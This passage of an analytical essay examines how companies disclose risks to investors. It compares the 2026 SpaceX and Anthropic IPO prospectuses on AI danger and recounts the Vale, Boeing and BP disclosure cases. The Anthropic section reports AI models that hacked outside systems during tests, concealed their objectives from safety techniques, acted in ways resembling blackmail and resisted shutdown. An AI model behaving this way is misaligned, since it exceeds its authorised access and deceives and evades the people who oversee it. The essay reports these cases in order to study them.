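Hope and colleagues measured specificity instead of quantity. Their software counted names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. It would count "Microsoft" but not "a supplier". To check the method, they asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections for specificity, and the ratings broadly agreed with the software's (a correlation of 0.51). On average, about 5 in every 100 words in the risk sections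 were specific, a lower rate than in the rest of the annual report.

In the three days around a filing, a company's share price moved by an average of 4 percent, up or down, after adjustment for the wider market. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added 0.08 percentage points to that movement. This effect is small, but a further test supported it. The researchers applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports for 2001 to 2004, when annual reports did not need a risk section. The score had no relation to price movements in those years, so specificity was probably not just a stand-in for some lasting feature of the company.

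Specific warnings also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish a best-case and a worst-case value for each share. If they understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the two values should be followed by a large surprise in the share price. Hope and colleagues found this relationship among the fifth of companies with the most specific warnings, but not among the fifth with the least specific. The comparison is based on 627 observations from a single bank.

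The most discouraging result for AI is that, when Hope and colleagues divided their sample, specificity had a detectable effect on prices only among companies that reported no research spending. The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant for trading volume but not for prices, so the price difference may be partly chance. It is still a reason to doubt that the average result applies to a company that mainly does research.

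### Longer text, weaker reactions

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors accounted for nearly all the added length. Hope and colleagues found that the risk sections also became less specific between 2006 and 2011, because companies added specific details more slowly than they added other words.

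Investors appear to have noticed the boilerplate. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) compared the years before and after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and found that the market had come to react less to unexpected risk disclosures. This is compatible with the earlier, more positive findings, many of which used reports from the first years of the requirement. If only exposed companies published a warning in 2006, investors could have used it to tell which companies were exposed, until most of the industry copied it.

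### What changes in wording reveal

Repeated text does make new text stand out to anyone who compares a company's reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly reports with their earlier ones. Companies that made large changes went on to do worse than those that made small ones. An investor who bet against the first group and bought the second would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year, beyond what standard measures of risk would explain. Changes in annual reports also predicted profits, news and bankruptcies.

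Share prices did not react when the companies filed the reworded reports. The information was public, but most investors had apparently not looked for it. This seems to conflict with *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, which found that share prices did worse around the filing of quarterly reports that updated the risk factors. The likely explanation is that investors can see from a quarterly update that something has changed, whereas an annual report mixes new sentences with dozens of old ones. If so, the SEC could make annual reports more useful by requiring companies to file a copy with the changes marked, which would cost them very little.

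The studies suggest that risk factors are informative mainly where they differ from competitors' warnings and from the company's own warnings the year before. Someone reading a single report sees mostly unchanged text and reasonably calls it boilerplate, because the differences emerge only when researchers compare thousands of reports. The findings on prices are averages across many companies, so they do not show that any particular company's warnings are honest or complete.

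Software now makes such comparisons easy. Sun, of a trading group at the University of California San Diego, tested a strategy based on *Lazy Prices* from January 2020 to June 2026, and reports a better return for its risk than that of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This is weak evidence, because the gains may have come from the kinds of companies the strategy selected rather than from the wording of their reports. *How Much of a 10-K Matters* (2026) trains software separately on the risk section and on the whole report to predict volatility as well as returns. Most earlier work tried to predict only returns, although warnings have more to do with how uncertain a company's future is than with whether its shares will rise.

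Machine reading can also detect boilerplate on a large scale. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which analyzes UK annual reports, describes its results as consistent with American evidence that warnings about AI have multiplied while details of mitigation have stayed generic. Romanek tried a simpler test, asking ChatGPT what risks a couple of companies faced. He found their annual reports "much more granular" than its answers, so at least those companies had included details a chatbot could not easily supply.

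All this research assesses risk factors by what happened to investors. None of it tests whether the warnings help predict deaths, injuries or damage to people outside the company, so a developer's risk factors could do well on every measure above without mentioning those harms.

### What the 2020 rule changed

The SEC's 2020 amendments introduced new headings and summaries to reduce boilerplate, but the first results were poor. Deloitte and USC's *Many companies struggle to adopt spirit of amended SEC risk disclosure rules* (2021) covers the first 88 S&P 500 companies to file under the new rule, 89 percent of which had lengthened their risk sections. Among those that wrote summaries, twelve mostly repeated the captions from the full section, often word for word, and only three ranked the risks by priority.

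Later reports by the same team, covering between 427 and 440 companies, found that the growth slowed but did not reverse.

| Annual reports | Average pages of risk factors | Average number of risk factors | Companies with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 12.2 | Just under 31 | Not required |
| First year | 13.3 | Just over 31 | 22% |
| Second year | 13.6 | Just under 31.4 | 23% |
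| Third year | 13.6 | 31.5 | 24% |
| Fourth year | 13.7 | 31.5 | 24% |
| Fifth year (to May 2025) | 14.3 | 32 | 28% |

The average risk factor section was about 17 percent longer after five years. The rule may not have caused any of this growth, since the pandemic began in the year the SEC adopted it and companies later added warnings about climate change, AI and tariffs. Without the rule, the sections might have grown even more. But the pandemic does not explain why they did not shrink, because the first 88 reports showed no net decrease even when Deloitte and USC excluded the text on COVID-19.

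The new headings did little to make the text more precise. Kingsley and Jaconi found that companies used an average of five headings, many of them as broad as "business" or "operational". In the fifth year, 75 companies put 20 or more risk factors under a single heading, and the longest group contained 54. Nearly a third of companies used the heading for general risks and listed about five risks each. The rest probably had generic risks too, but left them among the specific ones, where the SEC had least wanted them.

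The summaries do not seem to help ordinary investors either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Durney, Smith and Wynes (2021) gave retail investors a modified annual report and asked them to judge the company's risk. Some versions included a summary of the kind the SEC requires, and some had links between each risk and the figures it could affect. The experiment had 100 participants, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper. The SEC-style summary made no detectable difference to their judgments, but the links led them to see more risk where the company had more. In a separate test of 92 professionals, the links made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals already make those connections.

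A sample of 100 could miss a small benefit from the summaries, but the experiment suggests that readers need help understanding what a risk would do more than they need a shorter list. Investors need each risk linked to the company's accounts, while the public would need it linked to other information, such as the test that revealed the danger or the number of people it could affect.

### A generic warning and a specific one

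The first warning below combines ideas that Kingsley and colleagues found in large companies' reports. A fifth of the companies warned that their AI could be flawed or biased or could cause social harm, and 11 admitted that they might be unable to control its risks. The second warning comes from an imaginary developer, and all its figures are invented.

> Our AI models may be flawed, and others may misuse them. This could cause harm, damage our reputation and lead to litigation. Our efforts to manage these risks may not succeed.

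> In August 2026 we tested our newest model, Harbor 3, on 50 problems that arise in making a dangerous virus. It solved 34, our previous model solved 12, and the experts we hired solved 20 on average. In October we released Harbor 3 to 40 million users with a filter meant to block such requests. Outside testers got past the filter in nine hours, and we have not fully fixed the weakness. Four of our seven senior safety researchers had advised us to delay the release. A virus made with the model's help could kill many people who have never used our products. Our executives put the chance of this in the next year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. The damage could exceed the value of everything we own, and our insurance does not cover it.

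| Fact the rewrite adds | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and the date of the test | Check whether a newer model has gone untested |
| Its score, beside those of the older model and the experts | See how fast the danger is growing, and that the model already outperforms specialists |
| The release date and number of users | Judge how many people could misuse it |
| The time testers needed to get past the filter | Judge how much protection the filter gives |
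| The researchers' advice against release | Ask the board why the company overruled them |
| The people at risk and the range of probabilities | Compare the danger with others that society regulates |
| The limits of the company's money and insurance | See who would bear the cost |

No competitor could copy the second warning unchanged. It omits the test problems and how the testers got past the filter, because those details would help an attacker more than an investor. The test result and the unrepaired filter are probably material, but a cautious lawyer would try to cut the executives' estimates and the researchers' dissent.

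Names and numbers alone are not enough to make a disclosure useful. Alphabet raises its score on a count like Hope and colleagues' when it mentions the laws of California and New York, but readers learn nothing about its models. The useful details in the rewrite are those only the company knows.

Investors' response to such a warning is hard to predict. Arikan found in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* that lay investors who already had some information about a risk reacted less strongly to a generic warning than to a specific one. But in the experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific details made people more willing to invest when the text focused on the causes of a risk, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A developer that explained exactly how its model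 could help to make a virus might therefore lose fewer investors than its lawyers feared, but it might also leave some readers calmer than they should be.

The developer could reprint the first warning unchanged in its next annual report, but it would have to revise almost every sentence of the second. Anyone who compared the old and new versions could then see whether it had fixed the filter.

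## Two AI prospectuses compared

SpaceX and Anthropic both train frontier models, and in 2026 each had to describe its risks in a first prospectus. SpaceX is best known for rockets and satellite internet, but in February it bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both companies had to follow Item 105 and faced strict liability under Section 11, but they gave buyers very different accounts of what advanced AI might do to other people.

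In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted the pages each company devoted to risk. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the sums the companies raised.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First public filing | May 20, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| First day of trading | June 12, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
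| Pages of risk factors | 38 of more than 250 | 93 of 335 |
| Money raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |

The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of its candor. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), compares technology offerings and puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, came second with 50,400 words, though few people see quantum computers as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

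### SpaceX on Grok and on rockets

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, warns investors about two features of Grok, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. It says they present "heightened risks", including explicit or nonconsensual images, misinformation and abusive content, and that lawsuits, investigations and a backlash from advertisers could follow.

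The warning is fairly specific, probably because the harm had already led to official action. SpaceX discloses that authorities in several countries are investigating allegations that its AI products were used to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It names an inquiry that Ireland's data protection regulator opened in February 2026 and admits it has previously lost access to some markets. As of December 2025, it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, which is why the filing includes a figure that Item 105 would not have required.

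SpaceX also plainly discloses the danger its rockets pose to bystanders. It tells investors that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated land, that one could break up in flight, and that people could die. It says that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, led to investigations, and that Starship could not fly again until the Federal Aviation Administration had ruled on public safety. Government testing of xAI's models before release, by contrast, depends on an agreement between the company and the White House. SpaceX seems to give the most detail where a regulator or court has already begun to establish the facts.

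### Guidelight's complaint

Shortly before SpaceX's filing became public, former OpenAI employees warned investors in an open letter that xAI's safety record could complicate the share sale. Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit that wants to create uniform benchmarks for AI developers, co-wrote the letter. According to *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO* (2026), the letter called xAI's record "serious enough to warrant scrutiny" but credited the company with recent improvements, including the expanded agreement on government testing. The group wanted SpaceX to disclose more so that investors could assess the risk. Guidelight later complained that the filing contained almost nothing on biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks.

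The first 13 of the 38 pages of risk factors contain the warning about Grok and a long entry on the laws that govern AI, but nothing on biological weapons. In those pages, "loss of control" refers to a rocket, and the cyberattacks are attacks on SpaceX's own satellites and computers. SpaceX comes closest to discussing catastrophic AI risk in a list of AI problems that includes "AI deception", which it does not explain. Like Alphabet, it mentions the frontier AI laws of California and New York as a source of cost but leaves out the catastrophes those laws are meant to prevent.

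SpaceX would have a weak case for calling these dangers immaterial on the grounds that it also launches rockets and sells internet access, because so much of its business depends on AI. Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while its satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion, and its growth strategy includes putting AI data centers in orbit. That strategy would be at risk if a disaster led governments to restrict advanced AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation even if its own models were not responsible, and SpaceX is exposed to the same risk.

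SpaceX was not generally reluctant to admit that its plans might fail. In April, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that an earlier filing was far more cautious than Elon Musk's public statements. In it, SpaceX warned that orbital data centers and settlements on the moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable. Securities law evidently led the company to be candid about ways its investors might lose money, which makes the gap on AI catastrophe more noticeable.

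Another complaint concerned xAI's staff. Four days after the shares began trading, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group told the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had warned that "continued turnover" could hurt morale as it tried to expand its AI business. If SOC is right, SpaceX gave buyers a generic warning about turnover without disclosing the departures that would have made it informative. The complaint came too late to help anyone who had bought in the offering.

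### Anthropic's warning about humanity

Anthropic heavily hedged the most famous sentence in its filing, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that "sufficiently advanced" AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if they lack appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or if they operate with great autonomy. Anthropic thus reports a concern that some of its own people hold, without stating whether the company shares it.

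The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He says that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. News reports were more favorable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls the risk factors "unusually exhaustive", and Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". The disagreement is mostly about the standard of comparison. Anthropic disclosed far more than other companies do in a prospectus, but it used milder language than some of its own staff use in public.

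Other passages are more direct. Anthropic itself states that "there is a risk" of AI systems acting harmfully "at scale without human intervention", whether because their goals differ from people's or because they try to preserve themselves. It also says that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Neither Microsoft nor Alphabet went this far about AI misuse in their risk factors. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. The sentence on weapons includes no test score or model name, so a reader cannot tell how much the models help or how skilled a user must be to benefit.

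### What Anthropic disclosed about its own models

During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. In one incident Mills describes, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

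The *Alphabet* and *Facebook* decisions gave Anthropic a strong reason to include these incidents. The incidents were already public, since ABC News had separately reported Anthropic's announcement that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. Describing them in the prospectus, however, exposed Anthropic to Section 11 liability to investors for its account. If the company had found signs that a model was evading oversight, investors could sue over its statement that it had not.

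Anthropic also warned that it may become harder to tell whether its models are safe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company as saying that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Mills adds that the models could work too fast for human reviewers to follow. He also notes that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

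Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could therefore undermine that research, introduce weaknesses into future models or operate outside the company's control. This may be the most useful passage in the reported text for judging the danger, because it describes one way the company's usual evidence of safety could fail. If a model helps design the test that its successor must pass, a good result is weaker evidence that the successor is safe. Anthropic does not say in the quoted passages how much of its safety research depends on models or how often people check the models' work.

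### Competition and the limits of insurance

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on having the most capable models, and that capabilities may advance faster than it can "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the business plan as a bet on using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. He also concludes that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

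Investors can use this information because a company that slows down may lose customers. The public would want to know which aim the developer puts first when the two conflict. A developer could show this by describing past cases in which it delayed a model, overruled its safety staff or released something despite an unresolved concern. A general statement that competition might come at the expense of safety doesn't distinguish one frontier developer from another, because it is true of them all.

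Anthropic also warned that, after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Investors would read this as a warning that the company could go bankrupt, but it also means that victims might go uncompensated. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion. US agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million per death, so that sum would cover about 130,000 deaths, and a pandemic that killed a million people would do several times more harm than the company could pay for. In the insurance warning, Anthropic comes closer than in any other reported passage to admitting that a developer can cause more damage than its shareholders can lose.

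### No probability

Nothing in the detailed coverage of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic gave a probability of catastrophe, and reporters are unlikely to have missed one. Nolan instead quotes a public estimate by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Evan Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent within the decade. The two are not directly comparable, because Nolan gives no period for Amodei's, but both are very high by the standards of other industries.

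Someone who read only the existential-risk sentence could not tell whether Anthropic's leaders put the danger at one in ten or one in a million. Item 105 does not require a probability, and Anthropic could make a good legal argument that buyers already knew Amodei's estimate from the press, so omitting it did not change the total mix of information. But the omission makes the filing most informative to people who already follow the subject closely, and it leaves the estimate outside the document that carries the heaviest penalties.

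Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic could probably have included the estimate as a sincere opinion with little risk of liability to investors. Other plaintiffs posed a greater risk. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company lists its own candor as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A precise figure would be more useful to those plaintiffs than a general warning.

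Hubinger's other admission, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, might have helped readers more than an estimate of extinction risk. Outsiders have no good way to check such an estimate because it depends on what every developer and government does, whereas whether a company has a plan is a fact about that company. The closest statements in the coverage are that Anthropic's safeguards are incomplete and that AI could progress, as Ortutay quotes, "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Both imply that the problem is unsolved, but less clearly than Hubinger's remark.

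### The five questions applied

The table compares the two filings using the five questions for any disclosure system. For SpaceX, the answers on harm and detail cover the first 13 pages of risk factors.

| Question | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the people at risk? | Yes, but they have little power to act | Yes, with heavy news coverage, but they have little power to act |
| Does it cover the harm they face? | Sexualized images and falling rockets, but not AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe, mostly as a cost to the company |
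| Is it specific? | On investigations and rocket failures | On the test incidents, but not on the chance of catastrophe |
| Is it timely? | Public for 23 days before trading began | Public for 24 days before trading began |
| Is there a penalty for falsehood? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's warning reached an unusually large audience because the news media picked up one phrase in it. Within two days, several national news organizations put the danger to humanity in their headlines. Some people who saw those headlines could also buy shares in the offering, since Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of them for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Twenty percent would be about $16 billion.

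Buying a share gives investors almost no control over either company. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for the shares it sold to the public, and SpaceX tells buyers that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Anthropic itself warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

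The harms covered in Anthropic's filing are almost the reverse of those in the annual reports of larger technology companies, which discuss bias and privacy but not catastrophe. Chakravorti finds that it covers catastrophic risk, job losses, rogue AI agents and the concentration of industry power, each described as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of people's abilities as they come to depend on a machine. Chakravorti, who wants a separate statement for the public, thinks these slower harms will eventually matter to investors as well. His argument is reasonable, but a company can more easily ignore a harm spread thinly over millions of people, few of whom will sue.

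Ortutay quotes several passages that describe danger as business loss. For instance, Anthropic warns that it might not be able to make its models safe fast enough, and lists the results as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The reader has to infer that a "safety incident" might involve deaths.

The timing of both disclosures was poor for anyone not already following the companies. SEC staff could comment on Anthropic's confidential draft for months before the public saw its warnings. SpaceX says its prospectus is accurate only as of its date, so investors depend on its later reports after the sale.

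Penalties were strongest when the companies sold their shares. Section 11 damages cannot exceed the price at which the company offered its shares, so investors could recover at most roughly what each offering raised, $75 billion for SpaceX and $81.3 billion for Anthropic. Few developers will ever have a larger financial reason to check a statement about safety. Both companies faced the same penalty, but their prospectuses differed because the law penalizes leaving out a danger only if the danger is material, and the companies could reach different views on that.

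### Candor or legal protection

There is a good case that Anthropic was candid. SpaceX had just completed what was then the largest share sale in history with a filing that critics said barely mentioned catastrophe, so Anthropic's lawyers had a precedent for leaving it out. Anthropic instead told buyers that its models can help with weapons, that people have defeated its safeguards and that it may lose the ability to measure alignment. It made these admissions about its own products in the past or present tense, and a rival or a plaintiff could use every one.

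The opposite case, that Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to include the warning, is just as easy to make. Almost nobody can sue over an excessive warning, and specific warnings help protect the forecasts in a first offering. Anthropic had also talked about existential risk for years, and investors could have sued over the contrast if its prospectus had omitted it. The central sentence attributes the fear to unnamed people and applies to systems without proper safeguards, so Anthropic can still say that its own systems have them.

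The warning also helps Anthropic's brand. The State of AI argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. Anthropic uses the risk in the same way in the prospectus, where the founders tell prospective shareholders in a letter that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay observes that the combination of great risk and great potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

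These explanations can all be true, and they fit different sentences. The general warning about humanity gives Anthropic legal protection and some publicity while doing it little harm. The statements about weapons, circumvented safeguards and declining measurements are more damaging to the company, although the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* decisions may explain some of them. The prospectus appears to contain little about danger that a close follower of Anthropic did not already know. Its main contribution was to collect claims the company had made in blog posts and interviews and make it liable to investors if they were false. That is a gain, but SpaceX's filing suggests that the law did not require it. Much of the difference between the two filings seems to have come from what each company had already chosen to tell the public.

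### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. On November 19 they opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell by 2.3 percent that day. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

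The sale shows that a developer can warn of human extinction and still raise a record amount of money. This is relevant to any company whose lawyers claim that candor would ruin an offering. However, the evidence comes from only one company, Anthropic, which was already famous for such warnings.

The price cannot show whether buyers believed the warning. They had known about it long before October, so the price may have had nothing new to reflect. Even a buyer who took the warning seriously might have paid the full price on purely financial grounds, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. People who refused to buy on moral grounds would have had little effect on the price as long as others wanted the shares they turned down.

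A change in beliefs about a survivable disaster should affect the price, but the effect could easily be too small to see. If the prospectus persuaded buyers that a shutdown by the government that would wipe out the company was two percentage points more likely than they had thought, the shares would lose about 2 percent of their value, or roughly $2 each. The Nasdaq fell by more than that on the first day, and Anthropic's shares moved seven times as far between the opening trade and the close.

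Other news could also have moved the price. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) mentions worries about the debt behind data centers, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia that led its chief executive to resign, and the coming change of control in Congress. It also notes that Anthropic's market value was well below the $2 trillion people had once expected. Slower growth is a simpler explanation for that shortfall than fear of catastrophe. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Some investors may also have paid less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June.

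A comparison with SpaceX does not show how the warning affected investors either. They valued SpaceX at $1.75 trillion in its offering, but they were paying for rockets and satellites as well as AI. To isolate the warning's effect, an economist would need two similar developers, only one of which gave the warning, or a day when a developer published alarming new evidence and no other news affected investors.

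The early trading also shows how little Section 11 protects some buyers. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost almost 13 percent by the close but could recover none of it under that section, because the shares were still above $83.

### OpenAI's prospectus

OpenAI's filing would allow a closer comparison, since OpenAI sells much the same products as Anthropic and has no rocket business. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its prospectus by the time Anthropic priced its shares. It is unclear whether OpenAI did. Tangermann, reporting on Anthropic's first day of trading, compares the company only with SpaceX and calls it the first exclusively AI company to go public.

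OpenAI's lawyers now have two very different examples to follow. They were already at work in September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the firms preparing the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would word a risk factor about the end of civilization. If OpenAI's lawyers follow Anthropic's example, the sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" could soon become industry boilerplate. Readers would then learn more from the parts that OpenAI could not copy, such as what its own models did in tests and what its safety staff advised.

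## When investor disclosure was tested by danger to the public

No AI developer has yet had to defend its prospectus after a disaster, but regulators and courts have judged what a mining company, an aircraft maker and two oil companies told investors about dangers to other people. Three of the four companies paid penalties, each years after people had died. The fourth, ExxonMobil, won at trial, though the judge said the ruling did not excuse its part in climate change.

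### Vale's dam at Brumadinho

Vale, a Brazilian company, is one of the world's largest iron ore producers. In January 2019, one of its dams near the town of Brumadinho burst, and the mining waste it had held back crushed a company dining hall, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). The collapse killed 270 people.

Vale's securities traded in New York, which allowed US regulators to act. In April 2022 the SEC (2022) sued, alleging that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet international safety standards. The agency said that from 2016 Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Meanwhile, Vale assured investors in its sustainability reports and other public filings that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams were certified.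 It raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets while allegedly concealing the danger.

Vale denied the allegations but agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, made up of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in surrendered gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reports that Vale did not admit wrongdoing and that the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of its intentional fraud claims. No court therefore decided whether Vale had deceived anyone on purpose.

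The settlement equaled about $207,000 for each person killed and less than 6 percent of what Vale had borrowed. The SEC generally returns such money to harmed investors or sends it to the Treasury, so the families of the dead had to seek compensation from other sources. By 2022, Vale had spent billions on compensation and safety improvements, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *SEC Sues Brazilian Mining Company Over Dam Safety* (2022).

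Investors had financial reasons to want the truth about the dam. Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse, which exceeds the $2.7 billion that the 270 deaths come to at the US agencies' figure of roughly $10 million each. Lenders who knew about the audits might have demanded repairs. But the SEC alleged that Vale had also misled local governments and communities, who needed the truth more urgently than any lender because they could have moved people out of the way.

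### Boeing between two crashes

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight control function that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot.

A month after the Indonesian crash, Boeing issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. It picked out facts suggesting pilot error and poor maintenance from an official Indonesian report, and it called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had started to redesign it, but the press release mentioned neither fact. About six weeks after the Ethiopian crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had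 been no "surprise or gap" in the plane's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

Boeing issued the press release more than three months before the Ethiopian crash, when a franker statement might still have saved lives. It might also have changed nothing, since the US aviation regulator knew that MCAS had played a part in the Indonesian crash and let the plane keep flying. But with a franker statement, airlines and passengers, who knew less than the regulator, could have made their own decisions.

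In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The agency found only negligence. *Defendant Name*, NYU Law's database entry on the case, quotes the SEC's description of a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in speaking to the public. The SEC can enforce a provision of the 1933 Act that, unlike Rule 10b-5, covers careless statements.

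The penalties went into a fund for people who had bought Boeing shares from November 28, 2018, the day after the press release. Passengers' families could claim from it only if they had also bought shares in that period. In March 2026 the SEC's *Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund* released $218.2 million, including interest, to eligible investors.

### BP's 5,000 barrels a day

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010. Eleven people died, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. BP told investors about the leak on Form 6-K, which foreign companies use for announcements between annual reports. On April 29 and again on April 30, it put the flow at "up to 5,000" barrels a day.

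The SEC (2012) alleged that BP by then had at least five calculations, estimates or sets of data showing a much higher flow. Some of its internal data put the potential rate as high as 146,000 barrels a day. None of these data suggested that 5,000 was an upper limit or the best estimate. On May 4 BP repeated the 5,000 figure but attributed it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The SEC considered this misleading too, because BP left out its own higher numbers. Investors can still sue over half-truths of this kind under *Macquarie*.

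BP's executives publicly defended the figure in May and dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering. In August, a group of government and academic experts settled on an estimate of 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, more than ten times what BP had reported, but BP never corrected its filings.

The false figure came after the explosion, but it could still have hurt people along the coast. Engineers need to know how fast oil is flowing to choose a way of stopping it, and coastal towns need to know how much oil to prepare for. BP's investors wanted the same number to estimate the company's liabilities.

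BP settled with the SEC in November 2012 for $525 million, then the third-largest penalty in the agency's history. In *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP*, the SEC's enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, said the money would compensate investors. On the same day, BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges and pay $4 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion in Gulf Spill; SEC Levies Huge Penalty* (2012). More than half of that $4 billion went to restoring the Gulf's environment. One of the charges was obstruction of Congress, over what BP had told a committee about the flow of oil. The same underestimate of the flow therefore broke both securities law and the law against obstructing Congress.

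### ExxonMobil and the price of carbon

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015, after the Los Angeles Times reported that the company's internal assessments of climate regulation and fossil fuel use differed greatly from its public statements, according to The D&O Diary (2019), a blog on directors' liability. The state sued in October 2018. It accused the company of misleading shareholders about how it prepared for governments' attempts to limit the harm that its products do to the climate, not of concealing that harm.

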